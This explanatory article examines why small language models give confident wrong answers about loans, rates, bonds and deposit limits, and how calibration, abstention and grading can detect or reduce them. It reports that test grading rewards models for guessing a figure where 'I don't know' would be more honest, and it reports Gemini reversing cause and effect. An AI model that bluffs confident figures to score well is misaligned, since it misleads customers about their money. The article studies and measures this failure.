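# Confident factual errors in small language models answering personal-finance and banking questions, and how they are detected

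## Small language models and what counts as a confident error

A small language model is a text-generating program that needs little enough computing power to run on a phone or a single server. Banks and app makers use such models to answer customers' questions about accounts, interest rates, loans and savings. Some of the answers are wrong, and these can read exactly like correct ones. A confident error is a factually wrong answer that a model gives with high confidence. Researchers use "small", "wrong" and "confidence" in different senses, so error rates that look comparable may measure different things.

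### How a model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Developers train the model by adjusting its parameters, which are millions or billions of numerical weights, to improve its predictions of the next token in a large body of text. When a customer types a question, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the model produces a marker that ends the answer.

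The step from scores to probabilities has a setting called temperature. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the token's probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a customer asks what yearly rate a loan at 2% a month amounts to once interest compounds. The right answer is 26.8%, because 1.02 to the twelfth power is 1.268. After the words "The yearly rate is", the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to "24", 0.30 to "26" and 0.10 to "20". The 24 comes from multiplying 2 by 12, which leaves out the compounding. The software then chooses a token using these probabilities, without checking whether the figure is correct. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so everyone who types that question gets 24. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about three customers in ten see an answer that starts correctly.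 Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the share of "24" to 78%, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

The decoding setting also limits what a test can show. Wang and Brorsson (2026), in *Rethinking Scale*, ran 27 small open models on 20 financial datasets at temperature 0, which makes results easier to reproduce but hides how much an answer would vary if the customer asked again. Shirali, Ooi and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing*, compared eleven set-ups on household sensor data, running each at least three times on the same input because sampled outputs differ between runs.

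### How small is small

The usual measure of size is the number of parameters. A ceiling of about 12 billion is at the high end of current usage. Shirali and colleagues found no universal threshold. Some published definitions set the limit at roughly 5 to 10 billion parameters, while others require only that the model run at a practical speed on consumer hardware. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building a model into a mobile game, puts the typical limit at 3 billion. Wang and Brorsson set the limit at 10 billion but include a model of 10.7 billion in their list.

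Memory explains most of these numbers. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues estimated the memory a model needs by multiplying its parameter count by the bytes per parameter, then adding 25% for working memory. Phone models usually store each parameter in 4 bits, or half a byte. A model of 3.2 billion parameters therefore needs about 2 gigabytes, which is half the memory of an entry-level 4-gigabyte Android phone and the most they assume one app can use. By the same calculation, a 12-gigabyte phone or tablet can hold a model of 9.6 billion parameters. These estimates assume that other apps are closed, and they did not run the models on the devices. Speed sets a tighter limit. In *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2025), very few pairings of device and model stayed above 10 tokens a second once the model had more than 4 billion parameters. Neither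 limit applies to a bank's server, so the models that banks host themselves tend to be larger than those on customers' phones.

Some models are hard to classify by parameter count. In June 2026 Apple introduced two on-device models, one with 3 billion parameters, all used for every token, and one with 20 billion. The larger model keeps its parameters in the phone's flash storage and loads only 1 to 4 billion at a time, depending on the request. Its total size is over the 12-billion cutoff, but it occupies only as much memory at any moment as a small model. A result for "Apple's on-device model" is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear which of the two was tested.

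Low-cost commercial models are even harder to classify by size. Lelièvre and colleagues list no size for GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite. They put every model with unpublished weights in their cloud tier, but caution that models in that tier are not necessarily large. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), a comparison of small and frontier models at extracting facts from text, lists undisclosed parameter counts as "N/A". A low price or a name like "Nano" suggests a modest size, but such a model's error rate is only indirect evidence about models under 12 billion parameters.

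### Why banks and app makers choose them

Wang and Brorsson note that the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, restrict sending sensitive data to an outside cloud service. A large bank can build its own cluster to run a large model. A regional bank or boutique fund usually cannot afford to, so it uses a model with under 10 billion parameters, even though models of that size often struggle with multi-step arithmetic and specialist knowledge. Running a model locally helps protect privacy but does not guarantee it. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* lists logging, disk security and telemetry as remaining privacy risks. A local model on a phone also works without a connection.

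The case for small models on cost and speed has become less clear. *FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues, 2026) reports that its 12-billion-parameter banking model costs about $0.001 a query, compared with $0.02 to $0.05 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and gives a complete answer in 0.57 seconds on a single graphics processor. Hosted models have become much cheaper than GPT-4.1. By November 2026, Lelièvre and colleagues had identified one, Qwen3.7 Flash, that cost no more than $0.10 per million tokens and scored 96.4% on their English-language test. At that price, a 2,000-token query costs $0.0002, a fifth of the figure for the banking model. A bank that still prefers to run a small model itself probably does so more to control its data and software than to save money.

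### Errors, unsupported claims, old facts and bad advice

The common word for false output is hallucination. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines it as fluent, grammatical content that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence". A bank has good reason to distinguish inaccurate content from unsupported content.

A factual error is a claim that is false in the real world, such as saying that a loan at 2% a month costs 24% a year when interest compounds. An unsupported claim goes beyond the text supplied with the question. Katerenchuk and colleagues use a sample passage in which a savings account pays 2.5% a year on balances over $5,000. If an answer adds that the bank guarantees this rate for twelve months, the passage does not support it. Alansari and Luqman note that such additions may still be true. An answer that promises 2.5% on any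 balance is worse because it contradicts the passage. Checking answers against a supplied text catches both unsupported claims and contradictions, but it cannot show whether the text is correct.

Financial facts also change over time. US federal rules long limited certain withdrawals from savings accounts to six a month. The Federal Reserve removed the limit in April 2020, although a bank may still impose its own. A model trained on older pages can still present the limit as federal law. This counts as a factual error because the answer is false on the day the customer asks. Anyone grading answers about rates, limits or allowances therefore needs an answer key marked with the date it applies to.

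Bad advice differs from a confident error because every statement in it can be true. Suppose a customer owes money on a credit card at 22% and the assistant recommends putting spare cash into a savings account at 4%. Both rates may be correct, but following the recommendation would still cost most people money. A grader has to know the customer's circumstances to judge the advice, and competent advisers can disagree about it. The advice counts as a confident error only if it rests on a false claim, such as that the savings account pays a higher rate than the card charges.

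### Four things called confidence

Return to the customer with the 2% loan, and suppose that the reply is "The yearly rate is 24%."

The tone is confident because the sentence contains no "probably" or "I think". Customers see this tone, which depends only on wording. Well-formed output does not show that the content is correct, even when software processes it. *Less Is More* describes small models returning valid JSON, a structured data format, with the wrong values.

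Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model gives when asked how sure it is. Shirali and colleagues, for example, had models of 8 billion parameters return a confidence estimate and a short reason with each label. The reply to the loan question might come with "95%". The model generates that number token by token, just as it generates the answer, and the number need not match the model's underlying probabilities.

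Token probability is the probability the model calculates for a token, here 0.60 for "24". Reading it requires access to the model's output scores, which some commercial services withhold. For an answer of several tokens, the probabilities multiply, so ten tokens at 0.95 each give 0.60 for the whole answer. Long answers therefore look less certain than short ones, and researchers often average over the tokens to correct for this. The probability of an answer is also split among its different wordings ("24%", "24 per cent", "twenty-four").

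Resampling agreement, which many papers call self-consistency, avoids the wording problem. A tester asks the model the same question ten times with sampling switched on and counts how many replies mean the same thing. In this example, about six of the ten would give 24, an agreement of 60%. With greedy decoding in a fixed set-up, all ten would normally match, so the 100% agreement would be uninformative.

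A single wrong answer can have an assured tone, a stated confidence of 95%, a token probability of 0.60 and an agreement of 60%. If a study sets its cut-off at 90%, this answer is a confident error by stated confidence but an ordinary error by token probability and agreement. A confident-error rate therefore means little unless the study also reports the measure and the cut-off.

The measures can also fail together. If the model had given "24" a probability of 0.97, nearly every sample would have repeated the mistake. Alansari and Luqman note that detection methods that rely on uncertainty often miss a hallucination when the model has high confidence in the wrong answer. They add that resampling has difficulty detecting subtle factual errors.

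### Measuring whether confidence means anything

Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a model is well calibrated, about 95 in every 100 answers with a confidence of 95% turn out correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error. The tester sorts n answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and weights each gap by the size of the group:

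ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, assigns 95% confidence to every answer and gets 70 right. All the answers fall into one group because they have the same confidence, and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 25 percentage points.

A separate measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), shows how well the signal distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that the signal ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The 70 right and 30 wrong answers form 2,100 right-wrong pairs, all tied at 95%, so the AUROC is 0.5.

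Calibration error can improve without any change in AUROC. A developer could reduce the calibration error to zero by relabeling all 100 answers as 70% confident, but the AUROC would still be 0.5, so the confidence scores would not help the customer pick out the 30 wrong answers.

Ranking matters because it lets the assistant abstain, or decline to answer, when its confidence falls below a cut-off. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. A more useful signal for the same 100 answers might give 95% confidence to 60 of them, of which 54 are right, and 50% to the other 40, of which 16 are right.

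| Signal for the same 100 answers | Calibration error | AUROC | Coverage at a 90% cut-off | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 95% | 25 points | 0.50 | 100% | 70% |
| Always 70% | 0 points | 0.50 | 0% | no answers |
| 95% or 50% | 7 points | 0.79 | 60% | 90% |

At this cut-off, the signal in the last row reduces the wrong answers that reach customers from 30 to 6, and those six are the remaining confident errors. The assistant also withholds 16 correct answers, so a bank has to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable for the type of question. Withholding a branch's opening hours or getting them slightly wrong does little harm, but either can do more harm when the question is about an early-repayment charge.

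### Where small models answer money questions now

Few consumer services are publicly known to run on a small model, and most of what those services do is narrower than explaining finance.

The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs the instant-payment system UPI, built a model called FiMI for its UPI Help assistant. It covers payment disputes, standing payment mandates and regulatory queries, according to Millennium Post's *NPCI announces domain-specific AI language Model FiMI built for India's payments ecosystem* (2026). By June 2026 it served more than a million users, The Next Web (2026) reported. Inc42's *NPCI Announces Four New UPI Launches During GFF Day 2* describes the model behind UPI Help as a small language model, but without a parameter count, that label doesn't show whether the model has fewer than 12 billion parameters.

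Il Sole 24 Ore listed the budgeting app MoneyCoach among the first phone apps to use Apple's local model. The app tells users whether they spent more than average that week on a category such as groceries, and suggests categories for new entries, according to *How developers are using Apple's local AI models with iOS 26*, from September 2025. Neither feature explains a loan or an interest rate. Using Apple's software framework also no longer guarantees that an app runs a small model, because by 2026 Apple was offering developers cloud models such as Claude and Gemini through the same interface, according to its *What's new in AI & machine learning*.

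Research prototypes come closer to giving advice. Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by training it further on specialised examples, one as a wealth-management assistant and the other as a retail-banking assistant. Both scored higher than GPT-5 on how closely their answers resembled reference texts. These scores are a poor measure of factual errors, because they would barely change if an answer gave a rate of 3.5% where the reference had 2.5%.

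Two bank deployments use models of disclosed size and serve real customers. One is FinRAG-12B, which was running at more than 40 financial institutions by May 2026. The other is at Ryt Bank in Malaysia, where customers use their accounts mainly through a conversational assistant. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the bank's in-house model as having under 10 billion parameters and running on the bank's own infrastructure. In October 2025 it had more than 50,000 users and handled about 80,000 transactions a month. The assistant passes a question such as "What's the interest rate for savings acc?" to a component that searches the bank's help texts and writes an answer from them.

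That component's instructions forbid it to speculate beyond the help texts, but a later instruction has it answer general banking and financial questions from "common financial knowledge", which the model can draw only from its training. Chua and colleagues found hallucinations in fewer than 1.5% of cases in the bank's production logs, mainly in this question-answering component. The bank tolerates rates of up to 2% for harmless hallucinations outside transactions and 0.5% in payments and transfers. If the 1.5% covers payments as well as questions, the rate among explanations alone could be much higher. The figure also includes only errors that somebody recognised in the logs, and readers most easily miss wrong explanations given in an assured tone.

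## Why small models give wrong answers in an assured manner

A model learns its tone and its facts from the same text, but that text contains far more examples of the tone than of any one fact. Thousands of bank pages and news articles state rates and limits in flat declarative sentences, while the fee for one account may appear only a few times. When a customer asks about that fee, the model writes a well-formed sentence whether or not the figure is right. Alansari and Luqman point out that older language models often produced obvious nonsense, which made their false statements easier to spot.

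Tone alone doesn't explain why the model gives a figure instead of saying it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute such answers to the statistics of the training text and to how developers later grade their models.

### Generating and recognising valid statements

Kalai and colleagues compare two tasks. One is generating statements. The other, which they call Is-It-Valid, is looking at a statement and deciding whether it is valid. Half of the test items are true statements from the training text, and the other half are random picks from all the plausible wrong ones. Any language model can take this test: it accepts a statement if its own probability for that statement is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible wrong statements. The share of generated statements that are wrong, err, then has a lower bound that depends on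 the share of test items the model misjudges, err_iiv:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is a calibration gap, the difference between how often the model generates statements that pass the 1/|E| cut-off and how often such statements occur in the training text.

The bound follows from the two ways of failing the test. If the model accepts a false statement, it generates that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, so a model that accepts many false statements also generates many. If the model rejects statements that are common in true text, it must still generate rejected statements about as often as they occur there, to within δ. True statements among those rejected make up at most |V|/|E| of what the model generates, and the other rejected statements it generates are false. The factor of 2 appears because each half of the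 test contributes only half of err_iiv.

Suppose customers ask about monthly account fees, and each question has 500 plausible wrong answers and two valid ones, the correct fee and "I don't know". If the model misjudges 20% of test items and δ is 0.02, the share of its answers that are wrong is at least 0.40 − 0.004 − 0.02 = 0.376, or 37.6%.

The gap δ tends to be small after the first round of training on raw text, because a model with a large gap could lower its training loss by scaling some probabilities up or down. A well-calibrated model at that stage will therefore still make some errors. The bound doesn't make errors inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues note that a program would never hallucinate if it answered using a database of answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know".

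### Facts that appear only once

A model can work out compound interest from a rule, but it has to have read an account fee somewhere. For facts with no pattern behind them, Kalai and colleagues derive a second bound from the singleton rate, sr. This is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the total number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%,

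err ≥ sr − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Take 100 million training examples about birthdays, of which 20% are the only mention of that person's birthday. There are 364 wrong dates for each person. The correction terms come to about 0.005 and 0.015, so the error rate is at least 18%, less δ.

The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If many items in a sample appear only once, many others probably do not appear at all, and the share that appear once estimates how often the next question will concern a missing item. In the theorem, the errors fall on the facts that are missing altogether, because a perfect memoriser could recite anything it had read once. Real models need to read a fact many more times than that, so they are nearly as unreliable on facts seen once as on missing ones.

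This bound holds for a model of any size. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, which has about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Model size matters in the part of the theory on models too limited for their task. The same kind of bound applies there, with err_iiv replaced by the lowest misjudgement rate that any setting of the model's parameters could reach. The example is a model that predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it has only "out of" to work from, which doesn't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, so it gets at least half of a balanced set of such sentences wrong. The 24% answer to the question about a 2% monthly loan is probably another error of this kind, because the compounding rule is in any textbook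 and the model failed to apply it.

### Why guessing pays

After the first round of training, developers train a model further, partly to reduce false statements, and measure the result on standard tests. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so even an unlikely guess scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give "I don't know" some credit, though possibly less than an answer containing hallucinations. A model tuned to do well on such tests learns to name a date or a fee when a vaguer reply would be more honest.

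Their remedy is to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and to state the threshold t in the instructions. If p is the chance of being right, an answer earns on average

p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%, because three right answers earn three points and one wrong answer loses three. An answer with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average, and one with a 90% chance gains 0.6. The paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3; a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%. For questions about early-repayment charges, a bank might choose a threshold of 90%, which has a penalty of 9.

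The rule only helps if the model's estimate of p is accurate. The assistant would decline to answer the loan question if the model assigned the wrong answer, "24", a probability of 0.60, which is below the 75% threshold. At 0.97, it would give the customer that answer.

This part of the case rests on arithmetic and a survey of tests, and doesn't include an experiment showing that different grading changes a model's behaviour. Some grading has since changed. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now bases 10% of the firm's overall index on accuracy in a factual test, and another 5% on avoiding wrong answers to questions the model can't answer correctly. Under those weights, a model that knows half the answers and declines to answer the rest gains from a single guess only if that guess is more likely to be right than wrong.

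### How much a small model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual information models can store. They trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, with random birth dates, employers and universities, then calculated how many bits of information the models must hold to recall the details as accurately as they did. Models of many shapes and sizes held about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 after 100 exposures. Compressing each parameter to 8 bits did not reduce the amount stored, but compressing it to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

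Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings of tokens, which have no pattern to learn, so any success must come from memory. They found that models memorized about 3.6 bits per parameter. A similar experiment with random labels, in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), gave only about 0.8, so the figure depends heavily on the set-up. The capacity measurements that Morris and colleagues tabulate also come from models with under 7 million parameters, so applying them to a model with 3 billion is a long extrapolation.

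| Set-up | Bits per parameter | 3 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented biographies, 4-bit compression | 0.7 | 2.1 billion bits | 49 billion bits |
| Invented biographies, 100 exposures | 1 | 3 billion bits | 70 billion bits |
| Invented biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 6 billion bits | 140 billion bits |
| Random strings | 3.6 | 10.8 billion bits | 252 billion bits |

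The top row applies to phone models, which use 4-bit parameters. A 3-billion-parameter model on a phone would then hold about one sixty-seventh as much knowledge as a 70-billion-parameter model on a server at 8 bits, although it has one twenty-third as many parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li tried only one compression method, and others may lose less knowledge.

Even 2.1 billion bits would probably hold the whole of consumer finance. Picking one fee out of 1,000 plausible values takes about 10 bits, plus some more to tie it to the right product. But the fee shares that space with everything else in the training text, most of which is of no use to a bank's customers. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, mixing seven parts of junk with one part of useful text cut the capacity for useful facts 20-fold when each fact appeared 100 times in training. When each appeared 1,000 times, the loss was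 only 1.3-fold. A model therefore retains frequent facts better, and it probably doesn't retain a charge that appears on one page of one bank's website.

### Rarely stated facts go first

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, looked for the same effect in real models, using about 1,300 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points of accuracy. At that rate, going from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters would add about 22 points. The gain is about 10 points on the best-known facts and 38 on the third level, which roughly covers questions that a 32-billion-parameter model can answer and a 7-billion-parameter one can't. Li sorted the questions by which of six increasingly capable models could answer them, so the sorting itself produces some of this pattern.

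Small models often get details wrong even about famous subjects. For the most prominent institutions and places in Li's set, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47%. Pages that mention a famous bridge seldom say when it opened. Similarly, a small model may have learned a lot about a large bank but not its overdraft charge. Questions about founding years also got wrong answers 37–47% of the time, compared with less than 1% for capital cities. Li's explanation is that any four-digit number looks plausible as a year. Wrong fees and allowances can look plausible in the same way, although Li's questions are mostly about researchers, institutions and places.

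Newer small models don't seem to recall more facts than older ones of the same size. After accounting for size, Li found that a model's release date made no detectable difference to its factual recall, while scores on a graduate-level science reasoning test rose by about 2 points a month. A bank that replaces its 3-billion-parameter model with this year's version should expect better arithmetic on compound interest but about the same recall of fees.

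### Old figures, other countries and shared names

A customer might ask how much of their savings is protected if their bank fails. In the UK, the limit rose from £85,000 to £120,000 per person, per bank, on 1 December 2025. The old limit had applied for almost nine years, so pages that give it will outnumber newer ones for some time, and training on all of them pushes the model towards £85,000. Kalai and colleagues assume that training text is free of errors, and note that the mistakes in real text should make model errors more common. Outdated pages have the same effect as mistaken ones, even though they were correct when written.

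The deposit insurance limit is $250,000 in the United States and €100,000 in the European Union, and customers seldom name their country. A model trained mostly on American text may well tell someone in Leeds that $250,000 is safe, although the UK has a different limit. Kalai and colleagues use the term "latent context" for cases like this, where the error can't be identified from the question and answer alone. Their error bounds don't cover such cases.

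Some terms also change meaning between countries. Leaving fees aside, a loan at 2% a month has an annual percentage rate, or APR, of 24% under US rules, which multiply the monthly rate by 12. Under UK rules, which compound it, the APR is 26.8%. So 24%, the wrong answer for a customer who asked about compounding, is the correct APR for an American, and the training text contains both calculations. "Discount rate" can also mean either a central bank's lending rate or the rate used to value future payments. Large models face the same ambiguities, but small ones are more likely to have retained only the most common version of a rule. No study cited here tests this directly.

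### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Missing knowledge doesn't explain every error. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) started with trivia questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. They then put the same questions in different settings, and the model got some of them wrong. In one setting, someone with a childlike manner asks for help with a school project. In another, two students take a test, and the text contains spelling mistakes and says that guessing is better than leaving a blank.

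Simhi and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each with and without the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most likely first tokens, and how much repeated answers differed in meaning. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were still on the certain side of the cut-off.

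Those percentages are shares of the errors, not of all answers. Most models made more than 1,000 such errors on up to 20,000 questions, so the high-certainty ones are roughly 1% of the questions, but a confidence threshold would let them through. The same questions also tended to produce high-certainty errors in both settings. For Llama on one set of trivia questions, the two groups of high-certainty errors (measured by token probability) overlapped by 27%, compared with under 4% for random groups of errors of the same size.

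Assistant training made certainty a less useful sign of a correct answer. About a fifth of the Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more before this training, and about a fifth had 0.9 or more after it. Gemma 2 27B's certainty in its errors was as high as the 9-billion-parameter version's, or slightly higher. None of these questions was about money, but bank customers do write long, chatty messages with spelling mistakes, and a model that passes a test of tidy one-line questions may do worse with them.

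### Size does not set the rate of guessing

Size does not explain everything. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall introduced in October 2026, shows that it is not rare for the largest models to give a wrong answer when they could decline. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct. The rest of those responses are refusals and partial answers, so the figure is in effect a guessing rate. It doesn't measure how sure the model was.

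At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest guessing rate, 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had 11%. The most knowledgeable model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, answered 68% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong. Its guessing rate was therefore nearly 70%, because it gave wrong answers to about 22 of every 32 questions it didn't answer correctly.

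The guessing rate can also change while knowledge stays about the same. Gemini 3 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 56% and 55% for accuracy on an earlier version of the test, according to Artificial Analysis. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's guessing rate was 38 points lower. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly.

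Small models vary just as much. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about 1 billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. On the three hardest levels of Li's questions, Google's smaller Gemma models gave a wrong answer in 89–97% of the cases where they did not give a right one. The figure was 3–4% for OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and mini, whose sizes are not public.

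The share of all questions that get a wrong answer is the share the model can't answer correctly, multiplied by its guessing rate:

wrong answers = (1 − accuracy) × guessing rate

| Model | Accuracy | Guessing rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 69% | 22% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 11% | 5% |
| Invented small model that usually guesses | 20% | 90% | 72% |
| Invented small model that usually declines | 20% | 5% | 4% |

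The Claude guessing rate and the Gemini accuracy are calculated from published scores. Size mostly affects the accuracy column. A small model lacks more of the answers, so guessing at the same rate produces far more wrong answers than it would in a large model. A small model that declines to guess can make fewer errors than the best large models, but at 20% accuracy it leaves most customers without an answer. The guessing rate depends largely on training, which can also make it worse. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on new facts reduced hallucination at first and later increased it.

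## Kinds of error in explanations of rates, discounting and markets

An error rate counts arithmetic mistakes, wrong formulas and outdated rules alike, but they need different remedies. A calculator can correct the arithmetic, but the assistant still has to choose the right formula for a loan and apply current rules. PBS News' *Take a chatbot’s ‘confidence’ with a grain of salt* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults by Pearl.com, a professional-services platform, in which 19% reported losing more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. That figure doesn't show which errors cost customers the most, because it combines false explanations with poor advice and bad luck.

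Researchers have mostly classified errors on exam-style problems. *FinanceReasoning* (2025) sorts them into four groups: misreading the question, using a formula that doesn't fit it, taking the wrong figure from a table, and miscalculating. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025) adds categories for wrong knowledge and for answers that contradict the model's own correct reasoning. Neither scheme has a separate category for some mistakes found in explanations, such as getting cause and effect backwards. The table lists seven kinds of error, each with a constructed example.

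| Kind of error | Constructed wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Wrong sense of a term | "The discount rate in your pension quote is what the central bank charges banks." |
| Reversed cause | "When interest rates rise, your bond fund gains value, because bonds pay more." |
| Wrong formula | "A loan at a 5% flat rate costs the same as any other 5% loan." |
| Right formula, wrong arithmetic | "£10,000 at 4%, compounded monthly, grows to £10,470.42 in a year." |
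| Expired or foreign rule | To a UK customer: "You have three days to cancel a personal loan." |
| "Sometimes" turned into "always" | "Your minimum card payment is 2% of the balance." |
| Accepted false premise | "Your fixed rate should come down within a month of the Bank of England's cut." |

An answer can belong to more than one row.

### One term, several meanings

*FinReasoning* (2026), a benchmark for financial research reports, defines terminology confusion as replacing a correct term with a similar one that has a different definition or scope, in a sentence that still reads naturally. In *QuantEval* (2026), confusion between related concepts accounts for most errors on knowledge questions. One model in *RusFinChain* (2026), a Russian finance test, mixed up an option's intrinsic value, which is what the holder would gain by using the option now, and its time value, which is the rest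 of its price.

A model can also pick the right term but explain the wrong sense of it. For example, it might take the "discount rate" in a pension quote to be the Federal Reserve's lending rate to banks. The rate in the quote converts future payments into a value today. At a rate r, a payment due in t years is worth payment / (1 + r)^t. The term has a third sense in the UK, where a "discount mortgage" has a rate set below the lender's standard variable rate.

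Suppose a pension scheme offers a lump sum in place of £10,000 a year for 20 years. Those payments are worth about £148,800 today if discounted at 3%, and about £124,600 at 5%. A customer who thinks the discount rate applies only between banks won't see that the scheme lowered its offer by about £24,000 by using 5% instead of 3%.

The word "variable" causes similar errors. A tracker mortgage follows Bank Rate, the Bank of England's official interest rate, at a margin set in the contract. If Bank Rate falls by a quarter of a percentage point, the customer's rate falls by the same amount, unless the contract sets a floor. A standard variable rate can also change, but the lender decides when and by how much. An assistant that confuses the two might tell a customer with a £200,000 interest-only mortgage on a standard variable rate that the cut will save them £500 a year, even though the lender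 never lowers its rate.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, measured how often models fall back on the usual meaning of a word. They invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, gave some common words new meanings, and asked multiple-choice questions without supplying the definitions. GPT-6 Astra missed 36.5% of the questions on redefined common words, 12.7% of those on invented words and 4.2% of those on words in their usual sense. DeepSeek V4 Flash had higher error rates, ranked in the same order. Models seem more likely to misinterpret a familiar word with a new meaning than an unfamiliar word, which is a problem for banks because their terms and conditions redefine words like "balance" and "business day".

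In a larger set of the invented-vocabulary questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy rose from 70% to 97% when it was given the source's definition, but only to 71% when it was given an explanation it had written from its own knowledge. This is a reason for caution about model-written glossaries like the one the UK regulator, the FCA, tested by having GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simplify financial definitions. GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4 Flash are both large models, and a small model that follows instructions less reliably may gain less from a definition.

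### Cause and effect reversed

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell. Take a 10-year bond that pays 4 a year and returns 100 at the end. Those payments are fixed, so when market interest rates move, only the price can adjust. The yield is the discount rate at which the payments add up to the price. At a yield of 4% the price is 100. If yields on similar bonds rise to 5%, nobody will pay 100 for an income of 4 when a new bond offers 5. The price becomes

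Σ_{t=1..10} 4 / 1.05^t + 100 / 1.05^10 = 30.9 + 61.4 = 92.3

A buyer at 92.3 receives 4 a year plus a gain of 7.7 at the end, for a 5% return. If yields fall to 3% instead, the price rises to 108.5. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) likewise tells retail investors that when market rates rise, the prices of fixed-rate bonds fall.

The wrong answer in the table is persuasive because it is partly true. New bonds pay more after interest rates rise, so a bond fund's income gradually increases as it replaces old bonds. But a customer who put £20,000 into a fund of such 10-year bonds, expecting to gain from a one-point rise, would first lose about £1,540. Someone who holds a single bond to maturity still receives every payment unless the issuer defaults.

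Google's Gemini made this kind of mistake when Gary Smith, an economist at Pomona College and a persistent critic of AI, asked it and two other chatbots whether to borrow for one year at 9% or for ten years at 1%. *Large Language Models Are Often Wrong, Never in Doubt*, Smith's article in Mind Matters, reports that Gemini listed inflation as a drawback of the longer loan because it "could erode the purchasing power of your future payments". Inflation does that, but the lender bears the loss. With inflation at 3%, a fixed payment of £554 due in 20 years is worth £307 in today's money. The borrower's benefit depends on a fixed rate, since a lender can raise a variable rate when inflation rises. A customer who believes Gemini might turn down a cheap fixed loan.

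That was an early Gemini model, and none of the error counts discussed here has a separate category for reversals of cause and effect, so how often small models make this error is unknown.

### Wrong formulas

Lenders and savings banks express the same interest in several ways, and each needs its own formula. A nominal rate ignores compounding within the year, and an effective rate includes it. A savings account paying a nominal 4%, compounded monthly, has an effective rate of

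(1 + 0.04 / 12)^12 − 1 = 4.07%

UK savings providers advertise the effective rate as the annual equivalent rate (AER). The gap between the nominal and effective rates is trivial here but grows quickly with the rate, as in the earlier example of a loan at 2% a month.
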